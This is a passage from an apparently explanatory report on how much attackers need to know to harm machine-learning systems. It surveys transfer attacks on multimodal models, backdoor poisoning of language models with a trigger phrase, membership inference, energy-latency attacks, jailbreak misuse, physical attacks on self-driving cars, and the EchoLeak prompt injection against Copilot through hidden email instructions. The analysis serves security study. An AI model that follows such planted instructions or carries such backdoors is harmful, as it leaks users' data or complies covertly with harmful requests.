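How serious this is depends on how precise the attacker needs to be. An attacker could fairly reliably make a model misdescribe a photograph in roughly a chosen way, but would probably fail much more often to make it report a particular number on a sign.

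Researchers have since tested stronger attacks on newer models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods on 1,000 pairs of images, with a success threshold of 0.5. The table shows three of these methods, including the paper's own, PRAF-Attack.

| Target | M-Attack | MPCAttack | PRAF-Attack |
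|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 87.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 38.3% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 72.9% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 72.4% | 76.5% |

An older method that used a single surrogate failed every time against all six models. None of these attackers knew anything about the targets' internals, so the range from 0% to 92.5% comes from the choice of surrogates and the quality of the search. PRAF-Attack improves on M-Attack partly by matching the surrogates' intermediate layers as well as their final output. In a smaller test, removing that step cut its success rate on GPT-5.4 from 69% to 36%. The full attack takes less than two minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor.

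Newer models aren't consistently safer. GPT-5.4 resisted all three attacks better than GPT-4o. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which tested a different kind of image attack, also found the smaller GPT-5 models more robust than those in the GPT-4.1 series. But Claude 4.7 was easier to fool than Claude 4.6. When developers change a model, they can unintentionally make it more or less similar to the public surrogates.

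An attacker may not have to calculate a new disturbance for each image. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a way to calculate one targeted disturbance and add it to images not used to calculate it. On such images, the attack's success rate was higher than the best earlier method's by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0.

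An attacker can also combine transfer with queries by using a surrogate to prepare several versions of an image, then submitting them to the target one at a time until one works. If one version in five transfers, this takes five queries on average, far fewer than most attacks that start without a surrogate. The queries also show the attacker which of the submitted versions fool the target as well as the surrogate.

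### A weakness that people can learn

Attacks on programs that play the board game Go transferred to other models, and human players could use them too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well.

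The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. It was also simple enough for people to understand, and human experts used it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. A strategy like this can be explained in words, whereas a person would need a computer to use an attack that makes tiny changes to thousands of pixels.

This greatly reduces what later attackers need to know. The researchers needed access to KataGo to find the weakness, but a strong player who has learned the strategy can use it without that access. KataGo's developers can't stop such players by hiding the network's parameters. Wang, Gleave and colleagues also attacked versions of KataGo that had been trained to resist the attack, and found that the underlying weakness remained.

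## How does the attacker's goal change what they must know and the harm they cause?

An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer has a harder job than one who will accept any. Suppose an image x has the correct label y, and F gives the label that the model outputs. An untargeted attacker looks for a permitted change δ that raises the loss on the correct label:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y), \qquad \text{success if } F(x + \delta) \ne y$$

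A targeted attacker chooses a wrong label t and looks for a change that lowers the loss on it:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, t), \qquad \text{success if } F(x + \delta) = t$$

Every targeted success would also satisfy the untargeted attacker, because t is a wrong label. If εₖ is the size of the smallest change that produces label k, the untargeted attacker needs only the smallest of all these changes:

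$$\varepsilon_{\text{untargeted}} = \min_{k \ne y} \varepsilon_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_t$$

For example, a classifier might give a stop sign a score of 5 for "stop", 4 for "yield" and 1 for "speed limit", and output the label with the highest score. Suppose changing every pixel by 0.01 can close a gap of 1 between any two scores. An untargeted attacker then needs to change each pixel by just over 0.01 to turn "stop" into "yield". A targeted attacker who wants "speed limit" needs to change each pixel by at least 0.04. If pixels can change by at most 0.02, the untargeted attack succeeds and the targeted one is impossible, even for someone who knows every parameter.

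The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target, since an attacker who happens to want "yield" has no extra work to do. Not knowing the parameters also tends to hinder a targeted attacker more than an untargeted one, because targeted attacks transfer less well between models.

### Which mistake does the damage

A harder attack isn't necessarily a more harmful one. Suppose a company's malware detector labels each file "harmless", "spyware" or "ransomware" and blocks the last two. One attacker makes the detector label a ransomware file as spyware 95% of the time. This is a successful targeted attack, but the company blocks the file anyway. Another attacker gets the same file labelled "harmless" only 5% of the time. If they send it to 1,000 companies with such a detector, about 50 of them let it in. (All these figures are invented.)

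The expected harm of an altered input x′ adds up the possible mistakes, each weighted by its probability:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{k \ne y} P(F(x') = k) \cdot H(y \to k)$$

H(y → k) is the average harm done when the system treats a y as a k. In this example, H is close to zero for "ransomware → spyware" and large for "ransomware → harmless".

Many malware detectors have only two labels, "malicious" and "harmless". A malicious file can be misclassified only as harmless, so targeted and untargeted attacks are identical, and the most harmful mistake is also the easiest to cause. The opposite mistake, blocking a harmless file, is usually a nuisance, though it could be serious if the computer needs the file to run.

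To choose the most damaging label, an attacker has to know what the company does with each one. That information isn't in the model's parameters, so a white-box attacker may lack it and a former employee who has never seen the parameters may have it.

### One method, several goals

Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as interference that makes a system perform badly at its intended task and produce outputs that suit the attacker. Evasion is the usual example. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the model or its training data. In misuse, the attacker gets around a developer's protections against harmful uses.

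The same method can serve several of these goals. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. Someone who can get hidden instructions into an email assistant might use them to stop the assistant from working, make it give a false summary, or make it forward private messages. The attacker needs much the same knowledge each time, but the harm could range from a few hours of lost work to a leaked contract.

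### Poisoning a model that doesn't exist yet

An evasion attacker has to search for an input that exploits the model's existing parameters. Someone who plants a backdoor can instead prepare poisoned examples before the model exists, and the developer's training then fits the parameters to them.

The attacker instead needs enough access to put the examples into the training data and later put the trigger into an input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

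Language models learn from large amounts of public text, so anyone who publishes a web page might contribute to their training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens.

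With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size tested learned to output gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest, but needed no more poisoned documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for that model would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. If this result holds more widely, an attacker doesn't need to know how big the model will be or how much other text the developer will collect. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn from, which would offset the poisoned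 documents' smaller share of the data.

The result is much weaker evidence about severity, because the main behaviour tested was producing gibberish. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. An attacker could put the trigger on a website so that models produce nonsense when they read it, which would be an availability attack and, for most users, an annoyance. Anthropic describes producing gibberish as low-stakes behaviour and notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass a model's safety training.

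Souly and colleagues also tested two other behaviours on a smaller scale. In one experiment, they continued training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that teaches a model how to respond to users. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In the experiment with harmful requests, success hardly changed when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

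The researchers found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service without seeing its parameters. But an outsider would find it harder to poison fine-tuning data than web text, because developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors. An attacker might have to become a contractor or bribe one.

Nobody has yet shown that 250 web pages are enough to make a finished commercial model dangerous. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training. The German backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. Models with 13 billion parameters are also small by current standards.

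Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers' main difficulty was always getting their material into the training data at all. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make the page longer. This seems right for an attacker who controls a single large site, but the argument is weaker for one who can post short texts in many places, because posting 250 of them is much more practical than posting 155,000.

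Other kinds of poisoning require more knowledge. StingRay, for example, almost always failed against the malware detector Drebin when the attacker didn't know most of the features. A backdoor attacker can choose a conspicuous trigger for the model to learn, while a StingRay attacker has to build poison around an existing item, using features they may not know.

### Was this person in the training data?

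Membership inference usually relies on models doing better on examples they were trained on. If a hospital's model predicts a patient's outcome with unusual confidence and accuracy, the patient's record may have been in its training data. The simplest attack calculates the model's loss on the record and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold.

A single threshold for every record works badly, because some records are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, worked out the best possible attack under certain assumptions. It compares the loss on a record z with τ(z), the typical loss on that record for models that were not trained on it. Leaving out an average over the other records, which the attacker doesn't know, the probability of membership is:

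$$P(\text{member}) = \sigma\left(\frac{\tau(z) - \ell(\theta, z)}{T} + \ln\frac{p}{1 - p}\right)$$

- ℓ(θ, z) is the model's loss on the record.
- T reflects how much randomness there is in training.
- p is the probability of membership before the attack.
- σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

For example, when T is 1, a typical patient's record might have a loss of 0.1 both on this model and on models that never saw it. The attacker learns nothing, even though the loss is low. Another patient, with a rare combination of symptoms, might have a loss of 0.5 on this model and 2.5 on the others. If half of the candidates are members, the probability that this patient is one rises from 50% to 88%. If only a tenth are members, it rises from 10% to 45%.

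The model's parameters, θ, appear in the formula only through the loss, so Sablayrolles and colleagues concluded that a black-box attacker who can see the loss can do as well as a white-box attacker. Their black-box attacker still needs a lot of information. A service that returns only labels doesn't reveal the loss, and an attacker usually has to train models on similar data to estimate τ(z).

### Do the parameters reveal more?

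The conclusion depends on an assumption about how training works. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that training is more likely to end at parameters with a low total loss, and that nothing else about the parameters matters:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{training data}) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i} \ell(\theta, z_i)\right)$$

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object that this doesn't describe stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train neural networks. SGD moves the parameters in separate steps, each based on a small batch of examples, and the steps don't shrink to zero. The parameters it reaches also depend on the loss's gradient and its curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. An attacker can't calculate either without the parameters. The best attack also requires details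 of the training, such as the step size.

Suri and colleagues turned this into an attack called IHA. It estimates how far a record would have shifted the parameters during training, and whether in the same direction as the rest of the data. They compared it with three other attacks on small models. The three columns of results are, in order, for models that classify shopping records, tell odd digits from even ones, and recognise clothes. Each figure is the share of members that an attack found while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, so guessing would score about 1%.

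| Attack | Uses | Shopping | Digits | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Loss | 0.97% | 0.97% | 1.00% |
| LiRA | Loss, plus 127 models trained for comparison | 4.70% | 2.77% | 2.98% |
| SIF | Parameters | 0.97% | 0.97% | 0.98% |
| IHA | Parameters, plus every other training record | 13.69% | 2.61% | 4.06% |

SIF did no better than guessing, even though it had access to the model's parameters. IHA did much better than LiRA on the shopping records, slightly better on the clothing data, and slightly worse on the digit data.

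However, IHA also requires every training record except the one being tested. To check whether this explained its advantage, Suri and colleagues gave the same records to an attack that used only the loss. On a smaller set of shopping records, IHA ranked a random member above a random non-member 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the loss-based attack, which suggests that access to the parameters does help. But LiRA scored 76.7% without access to the other records, so IHA's advantage over the best loss-based attack was only 2.4 percentage points.

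When Suri and colleagues ran IHA without knowledge of the other records, its performance fell severely. They therefore recommend it for developers and auditors who already have the data, and don't claim that it is a better attack for outsiders. They have the stronger case on the theoretical question, because almost nobody trains neural networks the way the 2019 proof assumes. But in practice, an outsider who steals the parameters without the data may gain little for this goal.

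More recently, Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues (2026) studied attackers whose knowledge was wrong as well as incomplete. In *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models*, they tested models that generate artificial tables of data, which a hospital or bank might share instead of its real records. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from real examples, then generates new ones by starting from pure noise. It tends to be better at removing noise from records it was trained on, which can help an attacker identify those records.

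A white-box attacker can directly measure how well the model removes noise. The black-box attacker has only the artificial table, so they train a stand-in model on it and measure that instead. Both attackers also train "shadow" models on similar real data to learn how members and non-members differ.

The main attack needed surprisingly little. Attackers normally trained 20 shadow models for the bank data and seven for the hospital data, but training only one lowered the white-box success rate by less than three percentage points. The attack also worked when the shadow models were larger than the target or had trained for longer. On the bank data, it still worked when the attacker's records came from different accounts or a later period. However, training the shadow models for far too few steps made the attack noticeably weaker, and using shadow models that were too small made it collapse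 on the hospital data.

The attack was much less successful when the data owner trained the model on more records, but more successful when the owner published a larger artificial table, because the black-box attacker then had more to learn from. An owner who keeps the parameters secret but publishes ten times as many artificial records as there were real ones may reveal much of what the secrecy was meant to protect.

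### When membership matters

The harm from revealing that someone is in a dataset depends on what the people in it have in common. Being in a study of patients with a rare disease reveals a person's diagnosis, whereas being in a supermarket's customer data reveals only that they bought groceries. The attacker could use the same method and have the same success rate in both cases.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that researchers exaggerate the danger. One reason is that most tests use equal numbers of members and non-members, whereas members are usually a small minority of the people an attacker might ask about. The share of accusations that are correct, called precision, depends on the prior probability of membership, p:

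$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

In one published test, LiRA flagged 4.1% of members (its true-positive rate, or TPR) and 0.1% of non-members (its false-positive rate, or FPR). Its precision was 97.6% when half of the candidates were members, but would fall to 82% if only a tenth were.

The same formula shows how much knowing the parameters could help an attacker. On the shopping records, when the attacks flagged 0.1% of non-members, LiRA found 0.98% of members and IHA found 7.52%. If a tenth of candidates are members, about 52% of LiRA's accusations would be correct, compared with 89% of IHA's. On artificial tables, Zamanlooy and colleagues measured success with 10% of non-members flagged. At that rate, and with the same share of members, only 53% of accusations would be correct even if the attack found every member.

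Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 membership inference attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 16 combinations met their standard of at least 95% precision when a tenth of the candidate records were in the training data. No attack met that standard while also using a practical amount of computation and targeting a model that a company might really use, meaning an accurate one that hadn't simply memorised its training data.

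Some of these conditions are stricter than a victim would want. An insurer or a blackmailer might act on an 80% probability, and a small clinic might well use a model that is below the state of the art. The review also rates any attack that trains two or more extra models as needing too much computation, which is hard to justify when the models are small. But the review is right that membership alone is not a serious privacy risk in most settings, and Suri and colleagues agree. Researchers often measure membership leakage because it is a convenient sign that a model might leak something worse.

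The most precise attacks also find very few members. One attack in the review never wrongly identified anyone as a member, but it found only 0.06% to 3.5% of members, depending on the dataset. As with wrong labels, it is much easier to succeed against anyone than against a particular person. An attacker who wants to know about one person would almost always learn nothing, while one who wants to embarrass a hospital by proving that its model leaks needs only a few confirmed names, whoever they belong to.

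### Making a model waste its time

An attacker can also harm a system by sending it inputs that take far more computation than usual, without causing a wrong answer or learning a secret. Researchers call these energy-latency attacks. Vassilev and colleagues classify them as availability attacks that require only black-box access.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, studied systems that pass an input through several models in turn. In one traffic-monitoring system, the first model detects objects. It sends each person to a face-recognition model and each car to a model that reads number plates. Face recognition takes about 10 billion arithmetic operations per person, and reading a plate takes about 332 billion per car. The total cost of an image is roughly

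$$C(x) = \sum_{v} n_v(x) \cdot c_v$$

where n_v is the number of items sent to model v and c_v is the cost of each. If an attacker alters an image so that the detector reports 80 people who aren't there, the system does about 800 billion extra operations. If it reports 80 imaginary cars, the system does more than 26 trillion.

AESOP is an attack that identifies which route through the system requires the most computation, then alters the image to send as much work as possible along that route. With full access to the models, it multiplied computation by between 329 and 2,407 in five systems. Three older attacks with the same access and the same limit on image changes focused on the detector without accounting for what came after it, and they multiplied computation by at most 117. Knowing how the system was put together therefore made a large difference, even among attackers who all had the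 parameters.

The gray-box attacker in this study knows the system's layout and can query and time each model separately, but doesn't have the parameters. Li, Ji and colleagues simulated this by building the altered images on a surrogate detector and testing them on two others.

| System | Computation, white-box | Computation, gray-box | Delay, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitoring | 329× | 3.6× to 4.2× | 303× |
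| Wildlife camera | 2,028× | 5.4× to 9.9× | 419× |
| Smart home | 870× | 3.8× to 5.2× | 2× |
| Motorway surveillance | 2,408× | 16.3× to 58.3× | 263× |
| Missing-child alerts | 622× | 7.3× to 12.9× | 5× |

The multiples aren't strictly comparable, because the detectors normally use different amounts of computation, but the attack was clearly much weaker without the parameters. Energy-latency attacks can work without inside knowledge, but they may do less harm, because an operator might cope with a fourfold increase in computation and would struggle with a thousandfold one. The gray-box attacker also had more access than most outsiders, who can query a system as a whole but not each model inside it.

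Extra computation doesn't always cause a long delay. The attack on the smart-home system multiplied the computation by 870 but only doubled the delay, because the system ends with a large language model that takes up most of the running time whatever the input. That result would suit an attacker who wants to run up the owner's bill, but not one who wants the alarm to arrive too late. The best route can also depend on the attacker's goal. In the traffic system, imaginary cars caused more computation but imaginary people caused a longer delay, because the system handled the many small face-recognition jobs less efficiently.

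All five systems used models with untrained weights, so the exact multiples are unreliable as predictions. Li, Ji and colleagues therefore built a more realistic traffic system from trained models. Constant attack slowed it from 0.578 images per second to 0.006, or about one every three minutes. Limiting the queues between the models restored the speed, but only because the system discarded 96.7% of the detections.

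### Getting a model to do what its developer forbids

For misuse, the attacker is often the model's own user, and the people at risk are third parties. Knowing the model's parameters seems to matter less for this goal than for most. The rewritten requests that worked in AI4I's tests required only a conversation with the model. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can go further and retrain it to stop refusing, but this requires the ability to change the parameters as well as knowledge of them.

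An attacker can also use poisoning to make a model comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues produced models that complied with such requests only when they included the trigger. An attacker who did this to a commercial model could keep the trigger secret or sell it, and a developer who tested the model without the trigger would see nothing wrong.

A jailbreak's success rate is a particularly poor measure of harm. Like most such studies, Souly and colleagues recorded whether the model complied, not whether its answer would have helped anyone. A model that explains how to pick a simple lock has broken its developer's rules, but the same explanation is in any library. The harm depends on how much more the attacker can do with the answer than without it. This in turn depends on how capable the model is and how much the attacker already knows about the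 subject. A beginner may gain more than an expert from a correct answer, but is less able to notice a wrong one.

The table below compares the attacker's goals, based on the experiments so far. The middle column covers knowledge of both the model and the surrounding system.

| Attacker's goal | Knowledge needed | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label (integrity) | Often only the answers to queries, if the model has no defence | Anything from none to serious, since the attacker doesn't choose the mistake |
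| A chosen wrong label (integrity) | The parameters, a good surrogate or many queries, and what the system does with each label | None if the label changes nothing; serious if it lets malware through |
| A hidden backdoor (integrity or availability) | Little about the finished model, but where its training data will come from | Gibberish in the largest tests; worse behaviour is possible but less well tested |
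| Finding out who was in the training data (privacy) | The model's scores or generated data, and similar records; parameters help most if the attacker has the other training records | Exposure of a diagnosis or other secret if the dataset is sensitive, otherwise little |
| Wasted computation (availability) | The layout of the system; the parameters make the attack far stronger | Higher bills, delays and lost data |
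| Forbidden content or actions (misuse) | Often only how the model responds to rewritten requests | Depends on what the attacker couldn't have done without the model |

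## When does a fooled model lead to a serious accident or loss?

A model's wrong answer harms somebody only if the error lasts long enough for the system to act on it, gets past any other sensors and checks, and changes what the system does. Somebody must also be in the way, and there must be too little time left to correct the mistake.

Suppose an attacker sticks a patch on a stop sign, and the patch makes a car's detector miss the sign in 90% of video frames. The table lists the steps from those misses to a collision. The probabilities are invented, and each applies only if the steps above it have happened.

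| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The car still hasn't registered the sign when it needs to brake | 30% |
| No map, second sensor or other check reports a stop sign | 20% |
| The car drives into the junction, instead of stopping for some other reason such as a queue | 50% |
| Somebody is crossing its path | 5% |
| Nobody brakes or swerves in time | 20% |

Multiplying the five numbers gives 0.0003, or three collisions for every 10,000 cars that pass the sign. That is far below 90%, but if 500 such cars pass each day, the patch still causes about one collision a week until somebody removes it.

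An attacker who wants a crash can choose a busy junction with poor visibility. If that raises the last two probabilities to 30% and 50%, a collision becomes 15 times as likely, even though the attacker knows no more about the model.

The steps can also affect each other. Heavy rain, for example, makes it harder for both the car and the driver to see, so multiplying the safeguards' average failure rates would underestimate the danger on a wet night.

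### Missing the sign at the right moment

Researchers used to judge attacks on road-sign detectors mainly by the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether such attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs with the patches from three published attacks and filmed them from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They then ran four detectors on the videos and fed their error rates into a driving simulator.

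The simulated car had a tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next, and software to plan its path and control its speed. It approached the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten trials at each speed. The most effective attack made its detector miss the sign in 71.2% of frames on average, but none of the attacks made the car run the sign.

The timing of the errors explains much of this. A car travelling at speed v that can slow down at a rate a needs a distance of

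$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), braking hard at 6 metres per second squared, that is 15 metres. One attack often hid the sign at long range, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. The tracker therefore had the sign on its list before the car needed to brake.

The 71.2% figure also overstates the patch's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five furthest ones the old model being attacked, YOLO v2, couldn't detect the sign even without a patch. By the same calculation, an untouched stop sign would score 66.4%, so the patch added only about five percentage points.

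Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to reflect how a car approaches a sign. Earlier attackers had trained their patches as if every apparent size of the sign were equally common. But a sign appears to grow faster as the car gets closer, so the camera records many more frames of it at small sizes than at large ones. The share of frames in which the sign is s pixels tall is proportional to 1/s², so a 50-pixel sign is four times as common as a 100-pixel one. The redesigned attacks sampled sizes in these proportions. They also concentrated on the distances between where the detector can first detect the sign and where the car must start braking.

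| Detector | Frames missed at all distances | Frames missed at critical distances | Runs in which the car ran the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 40% to 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 10% to 100% |

The ranges in the last column cover different speeds. The figures leave out speeds at which the car ran the sign even without an attack.

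The attacker had the detector's parameters both before and after the redesign. The new information was the car's approximate speed, its stopping distance and how long its tracker would retain an object. An attacker can estimate most of this without seeing any of the car's software.

### Four cars on a car park roof

A car on sale to the public may not behave like a simulated one. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars, all 2023 and 2024 models from popular American-market brands, which they agreed not to identify. They knew nothing about the cars' sign-reading models, so they built three published attacks on two public surrogate detectors and hoped the attacks would also work on the cars. Some of the cars read only stop signs or only speed limit signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign,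 attack and surrogate. The researchers tested each combination three times.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' inventors tested transfer between research models. Those earlier rates didn't predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, while one of the two that succeeded had a rate of 18.9%.

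Earlier claims about commercial systems were based on much narrower tests. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), for example, reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions. That may well be true of that system, but the later results show that tests on one car are weak evidence about others.

An attacker who picked a stop-sign patch at random would probably fail. But anyone who rented the vulnerable car model could test all six patches in private and keep the two that worked. A low average success rate across cars therefore doesn't mean that owners of the vulnerable model are safe.

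Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory is one reason for the failures. Three of the four cars could see a sign for a single second, lose sight of it for a minute, and still remember it until they drove past the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might read it. To make the car see a sign that doesn't exist, it needs to succeed only once. If the car has m separate chances to read the sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, then:

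$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - (1 - x)^m$$

If an attacker has five independent chances to fool a model, each with a 50% success rate, the attacker will hide a real sign about 3% of the time, because all five attempts must succeed, and plant a fake one about 97% of the time, because one success is enough.

The researchers applied a more detailed version of this formula to SIB, an attack that comes in both forms. They used SIB's measured success against research detectors at different distances.

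| Attacker's knowledge | Hiding a stop sign | Faking a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's parameters | 45.1% | 87.6% |
| Surrogates only | 12.4% | 64.2% |

In this case, the attacker's goal mattered more than their knowledge. An attacker who had only surrogate models and wanted to fake a sign did better than one who had the model's parameters and wanted to hide a sign. Faking a sign may be less harmful, though, because a phantom stop sign might cause a rear-end collision, whereas a hidden one can send a car into crossing traffic.

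Memory can't explain the whole pattern, because the car without it resisted every attack and the only car the attacks fooled had it. The test speed may have mattered too. The researchers drove at 5 mph, the car park's limit, so each car took about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, compared with about two seconds at 30 mph. Driving that slowly gives a car with a memory many more chances to read the sign, so hiding attacks might work more often on a real road.

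The researchers counted an attack as successful if the correct sign didn't appear on the dashboard. They didn't test whether any car would drive through a junction as a result.

### A lane that wasn't there

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes an attack that changed where a car drove. The researchers had broken into the driving computer of a Tesla Model S and studied its software in detail. They could feed altered images to the car's lane-detection network and see the result.

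The researchers first tried to hide a lane line from Tesla's network. This worked on a real road, but only with patches so conspicuous that they thought a driver would notice. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many worn and partly covered lines, so it had learned to fill in the gaps.

That led the researchers to try the opposite attack. They put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and the car mistook them for a continuation of the line on its right. Halfway across, it mistook the line on its left for the one on its right and steered into the oncoming lane. Nothing else in the car corrected the mistake, because the car based its steering only on the lane markings its cameras detected.

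As in the attack on the Go program KataGo, the researchers used their access only to find the weakness. Anyone who knew where to put the stickers could have exploited it in another car with the same software.

The same team also fooled the network that detects rain, turning on the wipers by showing it a picture on a television in front of the windscreen. Both attacks involved the same car and much the same knowledge, but this attack was a minor annoyance while the other could have killed somebody.

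According to Tencent Keen Security Lab's summary, Tesla replied that the lane result was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over with the steering wheel or brakes at any time and should always be ready to. This argument depends on the driver having enough time to react. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an experiment by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made lane-centring systems leave their lane within a driver's reaction time, so even an attentive driver might not be quick enough to prevent it.

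The team gained the most complete control through ordinary hacking. After breaking into the driving computer, they could steer the car with a wireless gamepad, without fooling any model. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability before it received the report.

### Speed and the time to stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues also simulated an attack in which a T-shirt printed with a pattern designed by other researchers hides a pedestrian from the car's detector. The shirt was the same at every speed, but the car hit the pedestrian in 7% of runs at 25 mph, 53% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph, averaged over three detectors.

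The difference comes from stopping distance. Under the braking formula, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph, so a faster car has to detect the pedestrian from further away, where the attack worked better. One detector missed the pedestrian in 3.8% of frames at 10 to 15 metres but in 75.7% at 20 to 25 metres. A speed limit can therefore reduce the harm from an attack without making the model more robust, and slower collisions also usually do less damage.

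An attacker can also improve the shirt. Redesigning it in the same way as the stop-sign patches raised the collision rate over all speeds from 47% to 82%. These figures are probably too high for a car with more than one kind of sensor, because the simulated car had nothing to check the camera against.

### When a changed path leads to a crash

Some newer driving systems use one large network to turn camera images into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked four of these planners in simulation. On one test drive, a patch designed to cause collisions had a 100% success rate against all four by the study's measure, but the largest increase in collision rate, shared by two planners, was from 16.7% to 33.3%. A patch with a random texture also scored 100% against one planner but caused no extra collisions.

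The collision rate depended heavily on the attacker's capabilities. It was 38.4% when the attack could recalculate its changes for every frame, compared with 13.6% for a single fixed patch. But an attacker who can rewrite a car's camera images as it drives has already broken into the car, and might find easier ways to crash it.

A changed path can be harmless or even helpful. *ReasonBreak* (2026) studied driving models that write out their reasoning, and found that successful attacks added about three or four collisions in its simulated tests. Sometimes, when the car was already driving badly, an attack pushed it away from one accident and towards another. Such effects show up only in closed-loop tests, where the car's movements determine what it sees next. A test on recorded video can measure how far the planned path shifts, but not whether the car would have recovered.

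Detecting a hazard doesn't guarantee a safe response, either. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested two unmodified driving models in simulated near-collisions with other road users. In about 96% of the crashes, the model hit a road user it had already detected. When the danger came from the side, one of the models crashed half the time, although it detected hazards better in those situations than in any others. An attacker may therefore be able to cause a crash without hiding anything from the car, by getting it into a situation it handles badly.

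*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats a car that freezes as a low-severity outcome and one that leaves the road or its route as a high-severity one. That ranking seems reasonable on a quiet street, but a car that stops suddenly on a motorway could cause a pile-up.

### What an agent has permission to do

If an attacker takes control of a language-model agent through prompt injection, the worst possible outcome depends on what the agent can read, change and send. The agent can't directly injure anyone unless it is connected to a machine that can. There are also often fewer steps between error and harm than in a car, since an agent may act within seconds and nobody may be watching.

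*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw that researchers at the security company Aim found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. An outsider could send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer the employee's question, it could send confidential information to the outsider without anyone having to click on anything.

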